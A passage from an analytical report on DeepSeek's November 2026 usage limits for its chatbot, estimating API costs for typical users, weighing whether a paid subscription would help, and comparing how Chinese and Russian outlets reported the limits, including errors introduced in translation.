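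Sending only "hello" in a new chat cost 0.000528 yuan in a test cited by 高恒说, so one yuan would cover nearly 1,900 such messages. 爱范儿 wrote that newcomers are often surprised to be charged several tenths of a yuan for a greeting. At peak prices, a charge that large requires at least 100,000 tokens of uncached context, so it can happen in a long chat after a break but not in a new chat.

The table gives estimates for a 30-day month, converted at 6.67 yuan to the dollar.

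| Use of V4.1 Flash | All off-peak | All peak |
|---|---|---|
| Light user, no web search | 0.7 yuan ($0.10) | 1.3 yuan ($0.20) |
| Light user, web search and reasoning every time | 13 yuan ($2) | 27 yuan ($4) |
| Heavy user of one long chat, cache intact | 16 yuan ($2.40) | 31 yuan ($4.70) |
| The same heavy user, no cache hits | 650 yuan ($98) | 1,300 yuan ($195) |
| One agent research task a day | 70 yuan ($10) | 139 yuan ($21) |

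The light user asks ten questions a day. Without search, each question is 200 tokens long, follows 1,000 tokens of cached conversation and gets a 500-token reply. The figures with search are based on a question about laptops that 爱范儿 asked at peak time. Answering it used about 67,000 tokens and cost 0.09 yuan. Most of the tokens were input, presumably text from the pages the search found.

爱范儿 also paid 0.08 yuan for the 16 searches behind that answer, and estimated that 50 yuan would cover almost 300 such questions. On 18 November DeepSeek stopped charging separately for searches that the model starts itself, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek drops separate fees for model-triggered web searches* (2026). Customers still pay for the tokens in the retrieved text. At peak prices, 50 yuan now covers about 560 such questions.

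The heavy user starts the month with a 120,000-token conversation and sends 40 messages a day. Each message is 200 tokens long and each reply is 500. By the end of the month, the conversation has grown to 960,000 tokens, close to the maximum. Rereading it from the cache accounts for more than four-fifths of the bill, and the user could save most of that by starting again from a summary every week or so. On V4 Pro, the same month would cost 107 yuan off-peak and 214 yuan at peak.

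The row without cache hits is an extreme case, but a badly designed program could cause it. If a program put the current time at the top of every request, or dropped the oldest message each time to save space, nearly all of its input would miss the cache. The bill would be 40 times as high, though the replies would look normal to the user.

For the agent task, 爱范儿 used Harness at its highest reasoning setting to research laptops costing about 6,000 yuan and write a report. The task took 19 minutes and used 55.6 million tokens, about 99% of them cache hits. The tokens cost 4.63 yuan, about 50 times as much as asking the same question in a chat.

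Most people who moved to the API for ordinary conversation would therefore pay less than the 25 yuan a month that ByteDance charges for its companion app. They would not know the amount in advance, but DeepSeek deducts charges from a prepaid balance, so they could limit their spending by adding only a little at a time. For someone who has never used an API, the setup and the risk of losing a chat are probably bigger obstacles than the price.

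### The "Coding Plan" in the website's code

Developers found the quota controls in the website's code the day before users began to report the limits. The page checked each model's allowance and whether the account was barred from chatting. It could also warn users that they were close to the limit and notify them when their allowance returned. IT之家 reported that these controls pointed to a dedicated package called "Coding Plan".

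Some who expected a consumer plan thought it would arrive with a model called V4.1 Pro. IT之家 described this as speculation, since DeepSeek had announced no price, tiers or date. The name suggests a product for programmers, who might pay a monthly fee to run a coding agent. Such a product would not help a student whose thesis chat had closed.

The quota appeared the next day without a subscription plan, so DeepSeek clearly had a use for the controls in a free service. This weakens the guess but does not refute it, because the same controls would also work for paying users. DeepSeek's Pro model was still V4 Pro on 28 November, so the expected occasion for launching a plan had not yet come.

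The cost panel that DeepSeek added in late November restarted the speculation. 财联社 thought it might prepare the ground for charging in the app. Showing users what their chats would cost is a sensible first step towards charging them, but the panel could also be meant to encourage shorter chats or steer heavy users to the API. By early December, DeepSeek had not announced a paid consumer plan.

### Whether a subscription would help

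A subscription would suit many of the users who asked to pay much better than the API. They could stay in the app, keep their history on every device and know the monthly price. DeepSeek could give them a larger quota, priority in the queue, or the ability to reopen old conversations.

差评 answered that DeepSeek lacked chips, not money, so subscription fees would not relieve the shortage. This is a good reason to doubt that a subscription would add capacity soon, but a weaker reason not to sell one, because a price also determines who gets the existing capacity. DeepSeek uses peak prices this way. A novelist who would pay 30 yuan to finish a book probably values the service more than someone who chats with it out of boredom.

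DeepSeek was also still selling API credit to anyone who wanted it. A free user who moves to Chat Demo may still use DeepSeek's machines, perhaps more than before because they no longer have a daily quota. If DeepSeek had too few chips to serve paying chat users, it would have too few to serve API customers too.

Subscribers expect to be served in a way that free users do not, which is why Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July. If DeepSeek sold a million subscriptions in December, it would have to take the machines to serve them from free users, the API or training. Free users would probably lose out again, and some of them can't afford to pay.

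### Flat fees and heavy users

Unlike the API, a flat-fee subscription charges heavy users no more than anyone else. 差评 considered this the main danger of a subscription and pointed to two American companies. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because subscribers used it far more than expected. That July, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude's subscribers. One user on a $200 plan had consumed 11 billion tokens in a month, worth about $35,000 at API prices.

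That user shows why a company should not sell unlimited use to people who run agents, but a comparison with DeepSeek has to account for price. If the 11 billion tokens had the same mix of cached input, new input and output as 爱范儿's research task, they would cost about 916 yuan, or $137, at V4.1 Flash's peak prices. DeepSeek could hardly charge Chinese consumers $200 a month, so it would still lose money on such a user, but far less.

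Ordinary chat is a much smaller risk. The heavy user in the table consumes 16 to 31 yuan's worth of tokens a month at API prices. At the API's gross margin for the first seven months of 2026, the direct cost would be about 3 to 5 yuan. This estimate is rough because prices have changed since then, but a 25-yuan subscription would probably cover the cost comfortably.

While machines are scarce, though, serving a subscriber can mean turning away an API customer, so the relevant cost is what that customer would have paid, not the direct cost. On that basis, a 25-yuan plan earns a little on the heavy chat user in the evening, loses a little during office hours, and loses a lot on anyone who runs an agent all day.

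Companies can limit such losses with caps, and many now do. In November 2026 ChatGPT had a free tier and several paid ones, with different models and allowances, according to 高恒说. Kimi's members have a shared allowance for deep research, slides, coding and agents, which is reduced by the tokens each task uses. These subscribers in effect buy a monthly package of computing. Free users get less, and on ChatGPT their context is sometimes shorter.

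差评 predicted that a paid DeepSeek plan with usage caps would draw even angrier reviews, accusing the company of taking money and still limiting use. Some people would surely complain, but subscribers who can see their allowance before they pay are better off than November's free users, who learned of theirs when it ran out.

### DeepSeek's reasons to wait

Subscription revenue would pay for little of what DeepSeek plans to do. If 1% of September's 123 million monthly users paid 25 yuan a month, the company would take in about 370 million yuan a year, around 5% of its annualised revenue and 0.35% of what it raised in October. 影子备忘录's *DeepSeek限额，C端付费的前奏？* (2026), another column on TMTPost, argued on similar grounds that DeepSeek would rather ration the chatbot, a by-product, than turn it into a business it has to maintain.

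The column relied on remarks that Liang Wenfeng reportedly made to investors. Liang called both consumer and business products by-products of the work towards artificial general intelligence, and recalled that DeepSeek had at one point not wanted to keep its consumer users, but they would not leave. These remarks fit the company's behaviour well. The column's other evidence is less reliable. It claims that DeepSeek had almost 200 million *daily* users in June, but QuestMobile counted 130 million *monthly* users in China.

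影子备忘录 also argued that a company preparing to charge would introduce the paid plan before limiting free users. Limiting them first is just as reasonable, because the company can learn how many people reach the limits and how much use they want before it sets a price.

Competition is another reason for caution. 财能圈 argued that if DeepSeek charged for basic chat, users would switch to Doubao or Qwen, which are similar enough. The column also cited an OpenAI forecast, reported by The Information in April 2026, that subscribers to its $20 plan would fall from about 44 million in 2025 to 9 million in 2026. OpenAI expected its $8 plan to grow from about 3 million subscribers to 112 million. If that forecast was right, consumers were still willing to subscribe, but at a much lower price. DeepSeek could keep basic chat free and charge only for advanced services, as Doubao does.

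On 16 October DeepSeek merged the teams behind its app, website, developer platform and Harness into a product department under Cui Tianyi, who had led Harness. 财能圈 expected the department to keep basic chat free, steer demand towards the API and perhaps charge for complex agent tasks. It thought advertising or a light subscription least likely in the short term. But it said a stock market listing could change this, because investors would ask how DeepSeek planned to earn money from its free users.

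## How the Russian and Korean technology press reported it

Three Russian technology sites, CNews, Лайфхакер (Lifehacker) and 3DNews, reported the limits on 16 November, the day they became news in China. CNews and Лайфхакер both relied on IT之家 and repeated its outdated figures, and they also made a few mistakes of their own. Korean-language news searches found no Korean report on the limits, only an English one from Yicai Global. The searches did not cover the sites of individual Korean outlets, so Korean coverage may exist.

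### From users' posts to IT之家

Users' complaints and screenshots began to spread online on Sunday 15 November. At 11:20 the next morning, Beijing time, the financial newspaper STAR Market Daily (科创板日报) published a three-sentence report, *因算力不足，DeepSeek对App/网页版限额使用* (2026). It described the seven-day rule, the cap of about 40,000 characters and the daily quota, and cited only "several users". Thirteen minutes later, National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) repeated the story under the same headline and credited STAR Market Daily.

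IT之家's report appeared on the news portal ifeng at 11:44. It listed the same three limits as STAR Market Daily, in the same order, and described the cap in almost the same words. IT之家 mentioned only users as its source, but it may have drawn on STAR Market Daily, or both may have worked from the same posts.

IT之家 also added two paragraphs on outages and demand. Most of the figures in them had already appeared in China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), including a count of eight incidents up to 3 November. IT之家 attributed this count to DeepSeek's status page and dated the incidents "since October", but by 16 November the page listed ten. A journalist counting from the page that morning would be unlikely to miss the 45-minute interruption of 7 November, so IT之家 probably took the total from China Newsweek or from another report based on it.

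DoNews published a near copy of IT之家's article at 11:50, without credit and with most of the same headline. It changed "yesterday" to "recently", which removed the date of the first complaints. The article's short description said that DeepSeek "cleared" inactive conversations, although users could still open and export them.

CNews published at 13:21 Moscow time (18:21 in Beijing), and Лайфхакер followed twenty minutes later. By then Yicai's article had been online for three hours and Zhidongxi's for two. Both of these articles mentioned the 72-hour version of the rule on idle conversations, and Yicai had a newer token count. The Russian sites could therefore have found better information by looking beyond IT之家.

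### Changes in translation

CNews (2026) ran the headline *DeepSeek не хватает мощностей* ("DeepSeek is short of capacity"), and went on to claim that DeepSeek was switching off old dialogues and that the daily limit ran out "instantly". IT之家 had not reported how long the allowance lasted. Yicai had found users who ran out quickly, in less than two hours, but not instantly.

CNews also made the cause sound more certain. IT之家 called growing demand "one of the sources" of the pressure on DeepSeek, while CNews wrote in its summary that a sharp rise in demand was the reason for the limits. Лайфхакер wrote in its headline that DeepSeek could not cope with the load, but in the text it said only that the models' growing popularity "may be" one of the causes. This last wording was the best of the three, because nobody outside DeepSeek knew how much of the shortage came from new demand.

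Both Russian sites described the daily quota as a limit on the number of requests, but the Chinese reports refer only to a daily "allowance" for conversation. A Russian reader might have tried to make the quota last by sending fewer, longer messages, which would not help if DeepSeek counts tokens.

Both sites also translated the cap on message length literally, as 40,000 "symbols", without specifying Chinese characters. In Russian, 40,000 symbols fill about 22 standard typed pages of 1,800 symbols each, while 40,000 Chinese characters hold several times as much text. None of these reports explained how the cap worked for messages in Russian.

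Лайфхакер added the word "daily" when it translated the quota notice, as Yicai Global did in English the next day. The translation is clearer than the Chinese notice, which did not specify a period, but it hides one reason users were confused about when they could return.

The Russian sites were more accurate than DoNews about old conversations. CNews wrote that DeepSeek was switching them off, and Лайфхакер wrote that it no longer supported them. Neither wording implies that the company had deleted the text. But neither site gave the date of the first complaints. CNews wrote only that the warnings had begun in November, and it illustrated them with a picture made by Google's Gemini instead of a user's screenshot.

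CNews also mentioned hints of a paid subscription in the website's code, which IT之家's article of 16 November had left out. IT之家 had reported those hints in another article two days earlier, so CNews may have read both.

### Sputnik's report for Chinese readers

Sputnik, part of the Russian state media group Rossiya Segodnya, published its report in Chinese at 14:43 Beijing time, more than three hours before CNews and Лайфхакер published theirs in Russian. Sputnik reported the limits in its headline and added that they had drawn attention to whether DeepSeek's free service was sustainable.

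Sputnik credited STAR Market Daily but also reported that some users had seen the period for idle conversations "tightened" to 72 hours. The newspaper's three-sentence morning report did not mention this. Sputnik published before Yicai and Zhidongxi, so it may have used a later version of the newspaper's story or found the detail in users' posts.

The word "tightened" suggests that DeepSeek first allowed seven days and then cut the period to three. Yicai and Zhidongxi reported that different users had received notices with different periods, and did not say that one came before the other. Sputnik also called the 72 hours a "retention period", which readers could easily take to mean that DeepSeek deleted conversations afterwards.

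Sputnik mostly added an explanation of the causes. It wrote that requests had surged and that a free service had no price to limit them, so the heaviest uses crowded out the rest. It also attributed the shortage of capacity to export controls on advanced chips and the time Chinese manufacturers need to produce replacements. It concluded that DeepSeek could manage the load on the free service only through hard limits.

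The argument about price is sound, and DeepSeek did have trouble buying chips, but Sputnik presented the whole analysis as fact without citing a figure or a named expert. DeepSeek gave no reason for the shortage in its notices. The emphasis on export controls suits a Russian state outlet, though that does not make it wrong. Below the text, Sputnik linked to its October story about the US government telling agencies to stop using DeepSeek.

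The Russian sites CNews and Лайфхакер attributed the limits to demand and did not mention export controls as a cause. Sputnik also told its Chinese readers about the restrictions on DeepSeek's supply of chips.

### Where the reports differed

The table compares the three Russian outlets' reports with two Chinese ones. The CNews entry for the token count refers to its opening summary.

| Report | Source it named | Explanation from DeepSeek | Users affected | OpenRouter week | Idle period |
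|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT之家 | Users | No separate announcement | Some had complained | 19–25 October | 7 days |
| CNews | IT之家 | No official statement | No distinction made | "A week", undated | 7 days |
| Лайфхакер | IT之家 | No comment | Apparently not all | 19–25 October | 7 days |
| Sputnik | STAR Market Daily | Notices citing a lack of capacity | Several had reported notices | None | 7 days, or 72 hours for some |
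| Yicai | Users | No published rules | Mainly heavy users | 9–15 November | 7 days, or 72 hours for some |

3DNews reported that DeepSeek had explained the limits, while Лайфхакер wrote beneath its headline that the company had not commented in any way. DeepSeek's only explanation was the notice in its app and on its website, so 3DNews and Лайфхакер probably disagreed about whether a notice counts as a comment. IT之家 had avoided the problem by writing that DeepSeek had made no "separate" announcement. Лайфхакер kept that word in the body of its article, where it also reported that the notices blamed a lack of computing resources, so the line beneath its headline is misleading.

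The Russian sites differed over who was affected because they reworded IT之家's report differently. IT之家 wrote that "some users" had complained, which leaves open how many others had met the limits without complaining. Лайфхакер inferred that the limits had apparently not yet reached everyone, while CNews dropped the qualification and wrote as if every user faced them. Лайфхакер was probably right, since TechNode also reported that only some users had received the notice about idle conversations. Neither Russian site described testing the limits itself.

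The old token count came from IT之家, which used the week of 19 to 25 October, three weeks before the limits. Лайфхакер copied the dates and the 801% rise, most of which reflected a new version's release date. CNews made this worse by leaving the dates out of its summary. By 16 November, combined traffic to the two V4.1 Flash versions had grown by about 19% in two weeks, but a reader that day would naturally have assumed that traffic had grown ninefold in the past week. OpenRouter's count for the latest week may not have been available when IT之家 published, but Yicai had it by mid-afternoon.

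Both Russian-language accounts omitted the 72-hour period because IT之家 had not reported it. This omission could have done more harm than the wrong token count. A user who read that conversations closed after seven days might have waited until the fifth day to ask for a summary, when a conversation under the 72-hour rule would already have closed.

Лайфхакер also repeated IT之家's count of eight service incidents and its availability figures. Shortly before the Russian articles appeared, 南方都市报 had reported ten incidents and explained that most were slowdowns. CNews called all eight "IT failures", although one lasted about three minutes.

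### What readers could do about it

Yicai repeated the advice in DeepSeek's notices to start a new conversation or export the old one, and mentioned the API as an alternative. IT之家 included neither point. Лайфхакер ended by telling readers that, until DeepSeek clarified the situation, they could only take the limits into account when working with long chats and texts. That was wrong, because they could at least export their conversations. CNews mentioned the possible subscription, but nobody could buy one.

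Sputnik offered its Chinese readers no alternatives either, but they could easily find some in the Chinese press, which within days published detailed guides to moving old chats. A Russian reader who relied on CNews or Лайфхакер would have had to know already that DeepSeek had an API exempt from the limits.

In August, Лайфхакер had published a more practical guide, *Почему не работает DeepSeek и что с этим делать* (Громова, 2026). It described DeepSeek as one of the few leading chatbots with free access to a powerful model and almost no limit on the number of messages. Based on the API's peak-price hours, Громова warned that the servers were busiest from 4 to 7 a.m. and from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. Moscow time. A user in Moscow could avoid those hours by chatting in the evening.

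The November limits made much of this advice obsolete, because someone who used up the daily quota in the morning could not get more by waiting for a quieter time.

Громова had also suggested a way to tell an overloaded server from a software bug. If DeepSeek failed at one action, such as uploading a file or continuing a conversation begun days or weeks earlier, but worked normally in a new chat, the cause was a bug. From mid-November, however, an old conversation could fail in this way because DeepSeek was short of capacity. Someone who followed the August guide and overlooked the notice would have concluded that it was a bug and waited for DeepSeek to fix it.
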